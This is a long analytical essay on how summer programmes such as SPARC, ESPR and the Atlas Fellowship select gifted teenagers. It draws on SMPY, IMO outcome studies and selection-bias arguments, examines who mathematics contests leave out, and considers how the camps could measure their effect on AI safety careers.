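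Even in these groups, a minority did most of the publishing. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed up 1,650 people about four decades after SMPY had identified them as in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. They found that 4.1%, about 68 people, had tenure at a major research university. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who joined the study at age 11, quoted the paper's totals of 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents in a 2015 post of the same title on his blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*. That is an average of 4.6 articles per participant, but if about a quarter of them published anything, as the table suggests, those who did averaged about 18. This fits the founders' premise that a few people produce much of a field's progress, although article counts are a poor measure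 of importance.

Makel and colleagues repeated the analysis with 259 children who had scored in the top 0.01% when Duke University's talent search tested them in the 1980s and 1990s. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% had at least one patent, according to Medical Xpress (2016). These rates are somewhat lower than those of SMPY's ablest group but still far above the national averages. Only about 19 people in the Duke group and 36 in the SMPY group had tenure, so chance could explain that difference in tenure rates. SMPY's leaders took part in the Duke study, so it was only partly an independent check.

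Besides mathematical ability, the future scientists in Lubinski and Benbow's study tended to have strong spatial ability, an interest in investigating things and an attachment to theoretical questions. Exceptional achievement also took exceptional commitment. Many gifted participants, especially women, chose law, medicine or administration instead of science, which Lubinski and Benbow consider a contribution to society rather than a loss. But a recruiter for a single field needs to know what a student will want to work on, and can't learn that from a mathematics score alone.

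### From the olympiad to research mathematics

SMPY's children were younger than the camps' students, so a study of IMO contestants, whom SPARC's founders hoped to recruit, is more directly relevant. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last IMO was between 1981 and 2000. They matched contestants' scores on the IMO's six problems, worth seven points each, to records of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015.

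They then estimated how much each outcome changed with one more point at the IMO, while controlling for a contestant's country and year.

| Outcome | All participants | Change for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point |
| Mathematics publications | More than 15,000 in total | 2.6% |
| Citations to those publications | More than 160,000 in total | 4.3% |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
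| Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

The average score was 16 points. On these estimates, a contestant who scored ten points more than another from the same country and year would be about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics PhD, and would have roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Scores on the harder problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones. The estimates count people who left mathematics as having published little or nothing, so some of the increase in publications and citations comes from high scorers staying in the field, and the rest from their producing more while in it.

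Agarwal and Gaulé also found that gold medallists who had earned a mathematics PhD published more and were cited more than graduates of the world's top ten mathematics departments. The difference was much larger for the highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

That figure is imprecise, because 0.2% of 4,710 is only about nine people. It also overstates the contest's value as a recruiting tool, because the comparison covers only the 145 gold medallists who finished a mathematics PhD, about two-fifths of all the gold medallists. A recruiter who meets a medallist at 17 doesn't know whether the student will go on to finish a PhD.

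The study counts only mathematics, which is an important limitation for AI safety because a medallist who became an AI researcher might appear in its publication data as someone who had stopped doing research. Agarwal and Gaulé also searched the web for the medallists' jobs. Among those from high-income countries, 26% worked in academic mathematics, 11% in other academic fields and 19% in industry. Most of the others had no professional profile online.

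Agarwal and Gaulé treat IMO scores as a measure of problem-solving ability in the late teens, whether that comes from natural talent or practice, and allow that success at the IMO might itself advance a career. Contestants from poorer countries published less than equally high scorers from richer ones, so opportunity matters too. Many people also become good mathematicians without ever enjoying contests. Even so, differences in score among some of the world's best young problem-solvers predicted large differences in later research, which is good evidence that selectors can spot some future mathematicians at school.

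### Are young stars and adult stars different people?

A December 2025 review in *Science* appears to contradict this. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined 19 datasets on 34,839 outstanding adults in fields such as sport, chess, science and classical music. They concluded that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are largely different people. For instance, international junior and senior athletes are "nearly 90%" different people, as are the world's top ten under-14 chess players and the top ten adult players.

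These percentages come from a formula that combines the two shares described at the start of this section. Let *P* be the share of early stars who reach the top as adults, and *R* the share of top adults who were early stars. Rearranged, the formula is

**Overlap = 1 ÷ (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)**

The overlap between the two groups is the number of people who were outstanding at both ages, divided by the number who were outstanding at either. Among athletes, 18% of international juniors later competed internationally as seniors, and 28% of international seniors had done so as juniors. The overlap is therefore about 12% (Güllich and colleagues give 13%, presumably from unrounded figures), so nearly 90% of these athletes competed internationally at only one of the two levels.

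The formula makes a good predictor look poor. If half of all early stars reached the top, and half of the people at the top had been early stars, the two groups would still be 67% different. In the contest imagined earlier, where stars are 1,500 times as likely as other pupils to become leading researchers, the stars and the leaders are 97% different. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis says the review contains a base-rate fallacy, in a post that Bubbles reproduced. Early stars are so rare that most top adults will come from the much larger group who weren't early stars, even if each star has far better odds.

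Güllich and colleagues calculate that the odds of reaching international senior level are 49 times as high for athletes who competed internationally as juniors as for other athletes. More than 70% of top seniors still come from those other athletes, because they make up over 99% of young athletes. The researchers argue that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want to produce the best adults. This doesn't follow for a programme with 30 places. Choosing only early stars will miss most of the people who eventually excel, but that is a good reason to choose differently only if the organisers have another way to find those people among everyone else, a much larger group.

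One of the review's comparisons seems to count against early testing even after allowing for the formula. The group of children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and the group of adults in the top 5% for pay are 99% different. Even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would be 80% different, because one is five times the size of the other. Chance alone would make them about 99% different, so the test seems to have predicted very high pay only weakly, if at all. However, pay is a poor measure of research achievement.

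### Were the best adults behind when they were young?

More surprisingly, Güllich and colleagues found in their review that, among successful adults, the very best had usually been behind the nearly best early on. For example, 508 world-class athletes had performed worse in their youth than 420 athletes who only reached national level. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had been rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but were rated 48 points higher as adults.

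In the review's comparisons of scientists, "early" performance means performance as a university student or working scientist. The review compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, using citation rankings over the 28 years before the prize or nomination. The future laureates started more slowly. In a German comparison, 45 laureates were less likely than 307 winners of the country's highest national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become professors. None of the comparisons among scientists is based on mathematical ability at 12 or 17, so they cannot directly contradict SMPY or the IMO study.

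Güllich and colleagues also found that the best adult performers had practised more widely when they were young. World-class athletes had typically played two other sports over nine years, and Nobel laureates had more training and experience outside their own discipline than winners of national awards. They suggest three possible explanations: trying several fields helps people find one that suits them, variety makes them better learners, and people who specialise later are less likely to burn out. They recommend that teachers of gifted physics students encourage them to take up a second subject, such as computer science or philosophy.

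By this standard, the summer programmes' teaching is better than their selection of students. SPARC and ESPR teach mathematically gifted teenagers a little about many subjects, but SPARC's founders set out to find the kind of early stars that the review advises against relying on.

### How selection can reverse a pattern

Soon after the review appeared, critics suggested that some of the pattern came from how its datasets were put together. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the researchers were "conditioning on a collider", and remarked that short players do well in the National Basketball Association (NBA). A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Entry to the NBA is one, because it depends on both height and skill. A short man gets in only if he is extraordinarily skilled, so height may seem useless or even harmful among NBA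 players, although tall people are far more likely to get in. Kell and Wai cite studies of professional players that found correlations between height and performance close to zero and sometimes negative.

The same thing could happen with scientists. The invented figures below describe 10,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 were early stars. The stars are four times as likely as the others to make a major discovery. Among scientists who don't make one, 30% of the stars win a national prize, helped by their early reputation, but only 2% of the others do. A researcher studies everyone who made a major discovery or won a national prize.

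| | Early stars | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All scientists | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Made a major discovery | 40 | 90 |
| Made no major discovery but won a national prize | 288 | 178 |
| **Scientists in the study** | **328** | **268** |
| Share of all scientists who made a major discovery | 4% | 1% |
| **Share of those in the study who did** | **12%** | **34%** |

Early success predicts higher achievement in the whole population, but it appears to predict lower achievement among the eminent scientists in the study, because the study includes many early stars who later achieved less. A researcher looking back would find that 31% of the discoverers had been early stars, compared with 62% of the prizewinners who had discovered nothing major. Güllich and colleagues report a similar pattern for Nobel laureates and winners of national awards.

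In a reply quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard argues that the negative relationship among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar case about research on expertise in general. It uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken a predictor or reverse its direction, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite".

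But this can't explain every comparison equally well. A commenter on The Common Reader who made the selection argument conceded that it fails if researchers choose people only by their adult success and then look back at their youth. In the invented example, if the early stars who made no major discovery had won national prizes at the same 2% rate as everyone else, only 19 of them would have entered the study instead of 288. Then 68% of the early stars in the study would have made a major discovery, compared with 34% of the others, and early success would look like a good sign again.

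The question for each dataset is therefore whether early success could have helped people get into it without making them better in the end. This seems quite likely for Nobel nominees and winners of national science awards, whose early reputations may have helped them get nominated or win. It seems less likely for the chess players, since the researchers chose them by their adult rankings, but there were only 24 of them. The athletes may fall in between, if early success kept some in a national squad who would otherwise have given up.

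Güllich and colleagues considered whether their results were statistical artefacts. They rejected restriction of range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones), partly because neither would explain the negative relationship among top adults. That reasonably answers those two objections, but selection of the kind in the table can produce a negative relationship, and it probably accounts for part of the result in science. This selection doesn't affect the evidence from the SMPY and IMO studies, because their researchers chose people when they were young and followed them whether or not they succeeded.

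### Why scores tell selectors less about the best applicants

Selection can also hide a real relationship without reversing it. A measure predicts less within a group that someone has already chosen on that measure, because its members differ less. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation between a test and later achievement in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of scores in the chosen group as a fraction of the spread in the population, a standard formula gives the correlation within the group:

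**Restricted correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)**

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with later achievement, and a camp admits students whose scores vary only 30% as much as everyone's. Within the camp, the correlation drops to about 0.17. Staff who watch these students might reasonably conclude that scores hardly matter, even though selecting by score had made the group much more promising.

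This may be partly why Shen doubted that ESPR's staff could predict which applicants would do well. His doubts are a good reason not to spend too long deciding who gets the last few places, but they don't show that ability is unimportant. ESPR's staff have also come to think that attitude should count for more, which makes sense when applicants differ more in attitude than in ability.

A test that is too easy makes the problem worse. Kell and Wai note that 1,700 students who finished high school in 2017 had perfect SAT scores, as did more than 2,000 the following year, and the test can't rank them. Atlas's benchmark of 1500 was useful for ruling people in but was little help in identifying who was exceptional among them. A test does better when it is hard for the people taking it. The SAT is hard enough to distinguish among very able 12-year-olds, and IMO problems among national champions.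 Kell and Wai use the SMPY results to argue against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. Studies of people with very similar scores can easily seem to confirm that idea.

### A good predictor doesn't show that a camp works

If early talent predicts achievement, a camp that selects for talent will have impressive alumni whether or not it teaches them anything. In the IMO study, 22% of contestants later earned a mathematics PhD, and all of them had competed at least 12 years before SPARC existed. If a camp admitted 30 similar students, about seven would be expected to earn mathematics PhDs without its help. If the students were high scorers, even ten or twelve PhDs might not show that the camp made a difference.

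The more accurately a camp picks future researchers, the more of its alumni would have become researchers anyway, so their success can make the camp look more effective than it is. An AI safety camp could still have a large effect by changing which subject its students work on, but a list of distinguished alumni doesn't measure that. To measure it, the organisers would need to know what similar students did without the camp.

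SMPY has the same difficulty. Stanley's team tested children and also offered them services such as faster courses. Lubinski and Benbow report that children who scored at least 500 could learn a year of a school subject in three weeks at a summer programme, and that those who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much. They believe such opportunities can greatly help talent develop. They may well be right, but comparing children by their scores can't show how much of their later success came from the help.

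### From mathematics to AI safety

None of these studies followed people into AI safety, so applying them to the camps means assuming that what predicts success in mathematics also predicts success in AI safety. This assumption is most plausible for the more mathematical parts of the field, such as the theory of how models learn. It is less plausible for work that depends mainly on running experiments, and least plausible for policy or generalist jobs.

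Agarwal and Gaulé point out that contests and research differ even within mathematics. An IMO problem has a known solution, and contestants must find it in a short time, alone and without books. Researchers must also decide which questions to ask and come up with hypotheses. These skills probably matter even more in AI safety, where people still disagree about which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. SMPY participants did succeed in many fields, which suggests that early reasoning ability is useful well beyond mathematics. But the SMPY researchers counted achievements such as doctorates, patents and tenure. An equivalent count for AI safety would have to separate useful research from research that merely gets published, or that makes AI more capable without making it safer.

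Another obstacle is that most SPARC students attended too recently for their research careers to be judged. Agarwal and Gaulé allowed at least 15 years between a contestant's last IMO and the end of their data, and 90% of those who earned a mathematics PhD had done so within 13 years. SPARC's first students attended in 2012, so in 2026 only the two earliest classes attended at least 13 years ago, and those classes probably had no more than about 60 students in total. At the 4.1% rate SMPY found, two or three of them would eventually get tenure at a major research university even without SPARC.

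## Whom do mathematics contests leave out?

Contest scores help predict who will do research, but only among students who enter contests. A contest can lead a teenager to a camp such as SPARC only if a school or coach offers the contest, the teenager enters and does well, someone mentions the camp, and the family is able to let them go. Many able students miss one of these steps and never apply.

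### Who gets the chance to enter

In the United States, selection for the IMO team starts with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The hardest of the first-round papers, the AMC 12, has 25 multiple-choice questions and lasts 75 minutes. About 100,000 American students took it in 2007. About 8,000 of them qualified for a second round, 500 for a third and 50 for a summer training programme, from which the organisers chose a team of six.

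*Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (Ellison and Swanson, 2016) reports that only about 3,000 high schools, a tenth of the national total, offered the AMC 12. These schools tend to have able students, so the economists estimated that about half of the country's high achievers could take the contest at school. Swanson was on her own school's mathematics team, but she told Knowledge at Wharton that the school didn't offer the AMC.

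Most students who could enter the AMC don't. In a later paper, *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, Ellison and Swanson (2023) roughly estimate that 20% of students with a perfect SAT mathematics score at participating schools take an AMC exam. If half of all such students attend a participating school, about one in ten takes part nationally. The AMC reaches a much larger share of students who already compete, since at least 80% of the top performers in several other mathematics and research contests had also taken it. But that figure doesn't cover students who never entered a contest.

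Outside the United States, a student's chances depend first on whether their country sends a team to the IMO. The 2026 contest had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Ethiopia, which has more than 100 million people, was due to send only observers (IMO, 2026). Agarwal and Gaule found that high-income countries, with about 15% of the world's population, supplied 48% of contestants and 64% of gold medallists between 1981 and 2000. This is partly because each country may send at most six students, which gives India as many places as Luxembourg.

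### Similar schools with very different results

Ellison and Swanson's 2016 study compared 1,984 ordinary public schools that offered the AMC 12, excluding single-sex schools and those with selective programmes. They counted students who scored at least 100 out of 150, which is about as hard as getting a perfect score in SAT mathematics.

Parents' education strongly predicted how many high scorers a school had. Each additional percentage point in the share of local adults with a graduate degree was associated with about 7% more high scorers, and each additional ten points in the share of pupils who qualified for free lunches was associated with about 20% fewer. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that schools in richer areas did no better. But they suggest that the few schools in poor areas that offer the contest may be unusual, so this is weak evidence that money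 doesn't matter.

Schools with similar families still had very different results. Ellison and Swanson estimated that 32% of schools produced high scorers at less than half the rate expected for schools like them. More than 11% produced them at over twice the expected rate, and 1% at over five times. The average school had 0.8 high scorers, so five times the expected rate would mean four at a typical school.

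Talented families might simply cluster around certain schools, or some teachers might be better at persuading students to enter. The researchers tested both explanations:

- **Clustering of talent.** Perfect scores on the SAT and its rival, the ACT, should cluster in the same way if families are the cause. They varied much less between similar schools than AMC scores did.
- **Uneven entry.** Almost every student capable of scoring 120 probably enters, so differences between schools should shrink at that level if entry is the cause. They grew.

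The better explanation is that most schools don't teach this kind of mathematics. Several of the surprisingly successful schools had a "star" teacher who had been there for years. Rockdale County in Georgia, where most pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, had a specialist science programme with about 40 students a year. Three of its students scored at least 100 in 2007, about ten times as many as the researchers would have expected from the entire county.

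Several studies of elite schools and gifted programmes, however, compared students who narrowly got in with students who narrowly missed, and found no gain in test scores. Ellison and Swanson reply that ordinary tests may miss deeper problem-solving, and that the strongest students may benefit more than those who barely got in. Students in their own study weren't randomly assigned to schools, so it can't settle the matter. But it gives good reason to think a camp that selects medallists is partly selecting students who had a good teacher.

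### Where the girls go

Girls made up 44% of the Americans who took the AMC 12 in 2007. Their share is lower among high scorers and keeps falling as scores rise. The last column of the table shows how many girls would be in a camp of 30 with the same proportion of girls as each group.

| Group | Girls | Girls in a camp of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AMC 12, 2007 | 44% | 13 |
| Perfect SAT mathematics score, 2007 | 32% | 10 |
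| Scored at least 100 on the AMC 12, 2007 | 19% | 6 |
| Top 500 AMC students in their final school year, 1999–2007 | 12% | 4 |
| IMO contestants, 2025 | 11% | 3 |

Much of the gender gap exists by ninth grade, the first year of high school, when students are 14 or 15. *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (Ellison and Swanson, 2018), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, reports 4.6 boys for every girl among the top 500 students in ninth grade. By twelfth grade, the ratio was 7.4 to 1, and the number of girls in the top 500 had fallen from about 89 to about 60.

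The gap widened mainly because fewer girls made a large improvement from one year to the next. The best students improve so much each year that a student whose score stays the same falls in the rankings. Girls were also more likely than boys with the same score to stop entering, and fewer girls joined late and did well immediately.

Disappointment puts off some students of both sexes. Ellison and Swanson compared students who had just missed the score needed for the second round with those who had just reached it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any difference in how many return the next year is probably due to missing the cut. They found that missing it raised the dropout rate by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points for boys and by 4.2 to 5.6 points for girls. The standard errors were as large as 1.2 points, so the difference between boys and girls could be due to chance. A Dutch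 study by Buser and Yuan had estimated 11 points for girls and only one for boys, but it had about a hundredth as much data. Disappointment therefore probably explains only a small part of the gender gap.

The girls who do reach the top come from very few schools. The United States sent teams to both the IMO and the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in 2007 and 2008. The median boy on the IMO teams came from a school in the 93rd percentile for AMC results, and the median girl on the China Girls' teams came from one in the 99th. Most of the boys had no schoolmate who had qualified for the national olympiad, while every girl had at least one. Paul Christiano, who was on the 2008 IMO team and later helped to found SPARC, attended a school that ranked about as high as the girls' schools.

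Nearly all the girls with this much talent are unlikely to live near a few dozen schools. More probably, boys in ordinary schools sometimes teach themselves olympiad mathematics or find it online, while girls seldom do so without a group to join. Equally talented girls at other schools may never learn what they need to score highly, so we can't infer from the scores how mathematical ability is distributed between the sexes.

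Andreescu, Gallian, Kane and Mertz (2008) studied the teams that leading countries had sent to the International Mathematical Olympiad over two decades, and concluded that many countries were failing to find and train exceptionally able girls. Between 1998 and 2008, 24% of the contestants from Serbia and Montenegro (and Yugoslavia before it) were girls, while Iran, Japan and Poland sent none.

Part of that spread is luck, because each country sent only about 66 contestants over the period. After allowing for luck, the share of girls averaged about 6.5%, with a standard deviation across countries of about 3 percentage points. A country one standard deviation above the average would send nearly three times as many girls as a country one below it. That is a large effect of upbringing or schooling, but even the first country's team would be about 90% boys.

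The share of girls at the IMO has since risen a little and then stalled. IMO's *Results* lists 69 girls among 630 contestants in 2025 and 81 among 609 in 2024. Girls have made up between 9% and 13% of contestants every year since 2007. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) began in 2012 with 19 countries and now attracts about 250 contestants from around 60, according to EGMO 2026. It hasn't visibly raised that share, but a camp that advertised to EGMO contestants would reach more than three times as many girls as one that advertised to IMO contestants.

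### Family income and missed talent

Patents are further evidence that many able children never get far enough for a recruiter to notice them. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked the patent records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records to find the incomes of many inventors' parents. Agarwal and Gaule cite their main result, that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama.

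Differences in early ability explain only part of this. Children with high mathematics scores at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but rich children were still much more likely to do so than poor children with similar scores. Bell and colleagues argue that exposure matters, because children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors. *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* repeats their estimate that American innovation could quadruple if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as men from high-income families. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the additional inventors would be as productive as the existing ones.

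One remedy is to test every child instead of waiting for someone to nominate them. Card and Giuliano (2016) studied a large school district in Florida that had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for gifted classes. The district began giving all its second-graders, aged seven or eight, a short ability test, and sent the high scorers for a full IQ test. The entry standard stayed the same, but the share of disadvantaged children in gifted classes rose by 180%, with increases of 130% for Hispanic children and 80% for Black children. When the district later dropped the test to save money, the old gaps returned, which makes it more likely that testing had caused the change.

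The study measured placement in gifted classes, so it doesn't show that the children went on to do better work. But it shows that adults who know a child well can miss ability that a cheap test picks up.

Universal testing would help much less at 16. Florida's test asked young children to reason about shapes and patterns, which they could do with little preparation. The AMC 12 tests school algebra and trigonometry as well as problem-solving, and strong contestants have usually practised for years. If every American 16-year-old took it, organisers would find some excellent students whose schools don't offer it, but they would miss those who could have been excellent with a better teacher at 12. A summer camp can look harder for students whose schools don't offer the contest, but it can do little for those who needed better teaching years earlier.

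### Equal scores, unequal careers

Even students who overcome all these obstacles don't have equal prospects. Agarwal and Gaule compared IMO contestants who had the same score in the same year but came from countries with different income levels. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They also published about 29% fewer mathematics papers and received about 43% fewer citations (the paper's figures, 34% and 56%, are approximations from a logarithmic model). The gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

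The researchers considered several explanations. Contestants from poorer countries may enter mainly to win a university place. They may also train harder for the same score, although richer countries usually have better training camps and materials. Poorer countries also tend to have weaker universities, and a graduate whose family needs money may take a better-paid job. Medallists from poorer countries did not appear more often in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, so there is no sign that they had moved to another kind of research.

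These gaps are far smaller than the tenfold gap between rich and poor American children. Agarwal and Gaulé point out that anyone who reaches the IMO has already overcome most of the barriers. This suggests that much more talent is lost before the IMO than after it.

Agarwal, Ganguli, Gaulé and Smith (2023) found that IMO medallists who had migrated to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who had migrated elsewhere, after allowing for their scores. This figure surely overstates the benefit of moving there, because American universities probably admit the most promising applicants. In a survey, medallists from developing countries often said the cost of study had kept them from going abroad, which suggests that some able people stay away only because they can't pay.

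If two applicants have the same score, the one from the richer country is more likely to become a researcher, so a camp that wants impressive alumni should prefer that student. But a camp that wants to change students' careers should consider which applicant has more to gain. SPARC has helped some alumni apply to American universities, and such help could matter far more to a student whose school has never sent anyone abroad. It can't replace a scholarship or a visa, though, and the camp's effect will be small if the student gets neither.

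### Who reaches the camps

Nobody outside the programmes can check how far they repeat these patterns. SPARC, ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship do not appear to have published any breakdown of their participants by sex, family income or type of school. A few details are public:

| Programme | Sex | Family income or schooling | Country | Contest background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | No figures found | No figures found | No figures found | Three of about 30 students in a recent class had been to the IMO |
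| ESPR | No figures found | No figures found | More countries in 2017 than in 2016; no count found | Focus on contest winners in 2017; no count found |
| Atlas | No figures found | No figures found | 18 countries among 111 fellows in 2022 | No figures found |

According to the SPARC figure, which comes from the camp's funding appeal on Manifund, the camp accepts many students who have never been to the IMO, though most of them may have done well in other contests. The Perse School, a fee-paying school in Cambridge, had four successful applicants to Atlas in 2022. If all four became fellows, that one school supplied nearly 4% of the worldwide intake.

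The programmes could easily publish counts of applicants and of students admitted. Both are needed because a camp with few girls might be rejecting them or receiving few applications from them, and the remedies are different. One year's figures would be hard to interpret. If 30% of equally strong applicants were girls, a camp of 30 would have nine on average but could easily have five or 13 by chance. Combining five years of figures would be much more informative.

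Students hear about SPARC and ESPR through blogs, forums and word of mouth, which probably also narrows the field, since these channels are unlikely to reach a representative group of teenagers. Shen thought ESPR should give less weight to additional technical ability and more to whether applicants already knew about effective altruism or rationality, because those students seemed to get the most out of the camp. That might improve the results per student, but it would favour teenagers who already read websites about these ideas.

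Each of the programmes' remedies removes a different obstacle.

Free places and travel money help families who couldn't otherwise afford a camp. They can't guarantee a visa, replace the wages a student would have earned that summer, or reassure parents who have never heard of the organisers. They also don't help students who don't know the camp exists.

**Puzzle-based applications** help students whose schools offer no contests. But students need fluent English to solve puzzles like Atlas's, and those with jobs or younger siblings to look after had a harder time fitting in Atlas's long second-stage form. Nobody has published evidence that these puzzles predict later achievement.

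**Recruiting more widely abroad** brings difficulties. ESPR's more international class of 2017 found it harder to communicate in English, and students had different ideas about how to behave towards a teacher. Shen thought the staff had not planned for this well enough, but many students told him that meeting people from so many cultures was among the best things about the camp.

Online formats would remove travel costs and the need for visas, and could reach far more students. But students would no longer live together, which is much of what alumni say they value. An online course might work better as a way to find students to invite to the in-person camps.

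### The case for contests

The alternatives to contests can be worse. A camp that ignored contest scores, which don't depend on adults' impressions of who is clever, would have to rely more on essays, references or personal recommendations. These favour students with articulate parents and attentive teachers, and the Florida study is evidence that adults' recommendations overlook poor and minority children in particular.

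Contests are also cheap for recruiters. Schools and volunteers run them for their own reasons, so a small camp that could not afford to run its own contest can benefit from a test that tens of thousands of students have taken.

AMC scores are also reliable. Among students who retake the SAT after a perfect mathematics score, only 15% get a perfect score again. AMC scores are much more consistent at that level and above. Ellison and Swanson report that students who scored between 115 and 125 on one AMC 12 paper averaged 119 on another two weeks later. High scorers also did well on a different kind of test. In Georgia's 2007 state contest, which started with 1,440 students and ended with written proofs, 15 of the 20 entrants who had scored at least 120 on the AMC 12 finished in the top 30.

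A supervised exam is also hard to fake. A tutor, a parent or a language model can help with an application form at home, so answers on the form are weaker evidence of what the student can do alone.

Finally, contests can find students nobody has heard of. One member of the American IMO teams of 2007 and 2008 was studying independently instead of attending an ordinary school, and others were the only strong contestants at their schools. A recruiter who relied on famous schools or personal contacts would probably have missed them.

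This is a good reason to take a high score seriously, but it doesn't justify holding the lack of one against an applicant, because most able students have never taken the test. SPARC, which doesn't ask for scores, seems to get this about right.

How much the missing students matter depends on the camp's goal. If contests reach only half of the students who would qualify, a camp can still fill 30 places with excellent students, who will be nearly as good on average as if contests had reached everyone. But the founders' argument was about the few people who might produce much of a field's progress. If contests reach only half of those few, a camp that recruits only through contests will miss the other half, however carefully it selects from its applicants.

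## Where do the summer programmes' participants end up?

SPARC, ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship have given teenagers about 1,000 places since 2012, but none appears to have published how many of its alumni now work in AI safety. The public evidence is a few named alumni, one staff member's estimates for a single camp, and survey answers from people already involved in the field. Three other school-age programmes have published more, but only one of them compared its participants with similar applicants, and its director found the result disappointing.

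### What would count as evidence

To learn where its alumni end up, a camp would first have to trace all of them or a random sample. The alumni who stay in touch with staff are also the most likely to have taken up the staff's interests. Suppose 9 of 450 alumni (2%) work in AI safety. If staff can trace only 100 alumni, including all nine, the share will appear to be 9%.

Alumni also need time to finish their education, so a survey two years after camp can record plans but hardly any careers.

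Neither task is very hard. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, one person manually reviewed the profiles of more than 600 participants in nine advanced AI safety and governance fellowships. Each of the summer camps has fewer alumni than that. Harvard's People Lab is using data from professional profiles to follow the careers of applicants to four public-service fellowships for up to 19 years, including applicants who didn't take part.

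That comparison is the difficult part, because talented students tend to do well anyway.

A lottery is the cleanest way to make the comparison. Suppose the staff have 30 places and 60 applicants whom they can't confidently rank. They draw 30 names and, years later, compare the careers of all 60. Because chance decided who got in, the two groups should be alike in talent, family background and earlier interest in AI, and a large enough difference in their careers is probably due to the camp. The staff must count everyone who won a place, including those who turned it down, because people who decline may differ from people who accept. They should also find out whether any of the applicants who weren't drawn went to another camp, which would make the difference smaller. If Shen is right that ESPR's 50th-best applicant might have done as well as its 20th, the camp would lose little by drawing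 lots between them.

A camp that won't admit students by lottery could compare the applicants just above its admission line with those just below. Applicants ranked 28th and 33rd, on either side of the line, are probably very similar, so if careers in AI safety are clearly more common just above the line than just below it, the camp is the likely cause. Ellison and Swanson used this method to study students who had just missed a contest's cut-off. It works only if staff record applicants' scores and admit strictly by them, and it typically needs about three times as many applicants as a lottery.

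### How many students a fair test needs

One year's lottery would be too small to show much about the camp's effect. If 6 of 30 winners and 3 of 30 losers went into AI safety, the winners' rate would be double the losers', but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +28 percentage points, so the camp might have had no effect.

If *p*₁ is the share of students who would enter AI safety without the camp and *p*₂ the share who would do so with it, a standard approximation is

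**Students needed in each group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The shares in the table are illustrative.

| Enter AI safety without the camp | Enter AI safety with the camp | Students needed in each group | Camps of 30 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 38 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 15 |
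| 5% | 15% | 140 | 5 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 | 2 |

A single annual camp would therefore take 38 years to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of alumni in the field. If the staff admitted the 15 strongest applicants and drew lots for the other 15 places, every figure in the last column would roughly double. SPARC, ESPR and PAIR could detect a rise from 5% to 10% with five years of students if they pooled their roughly 90 places a year, but they would then have to wait for those students to start work. They could learn something sooner by tracking earlier and more common steps, such as choosing a relevant degree or applying to a research programme.

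Both methods are also limited to measuring a camp's effect on applicants near the admission line, which leaves out the one or two whom any selector would have admitted. This matters for the founders' argument because if those few account for most of a camp's value, even a well-run lottery could fail to detect it.

### One estimate from ESPR

Shen's estimates for ESPR in 2017 are the most specific figures for any of the three programmes. He based them on survey data and his own impressions. He thought about 67% of the students (roughly 20) had got something out of the camp, and about 17% (roughly six) had got a lot out of it as an introduction to effective altruism or rationality.

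The headcounts imply slightly different camp sizes, since twenty is 67% of 30 students but six is 17% of about 35. This is a reason not to treat either percentage as a measurement. Students were pleased with the camp. When the staff asked how glad they were to have attended, 72% answered 9 or 10 out of 10.

Most of the students who did well by Shen's standard already knew about effective altruism or rationality. He had noticed the same thing in 2016, when he was one of those students himself. When a reader asked whether they would have become involved anyway, Shen said he thought most would not have become more involved without the camp, because they lived far from any strong community of people with these interests. But a participant from 2017 replied that they had already been involved and would have given significant time or money to effective altruism even without ESPR. The camp's main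 effect for them might have been more contact with like-minded people. The participant suggested surveying everyone on the question, but ESPR doesn't appear to have published such a survey.

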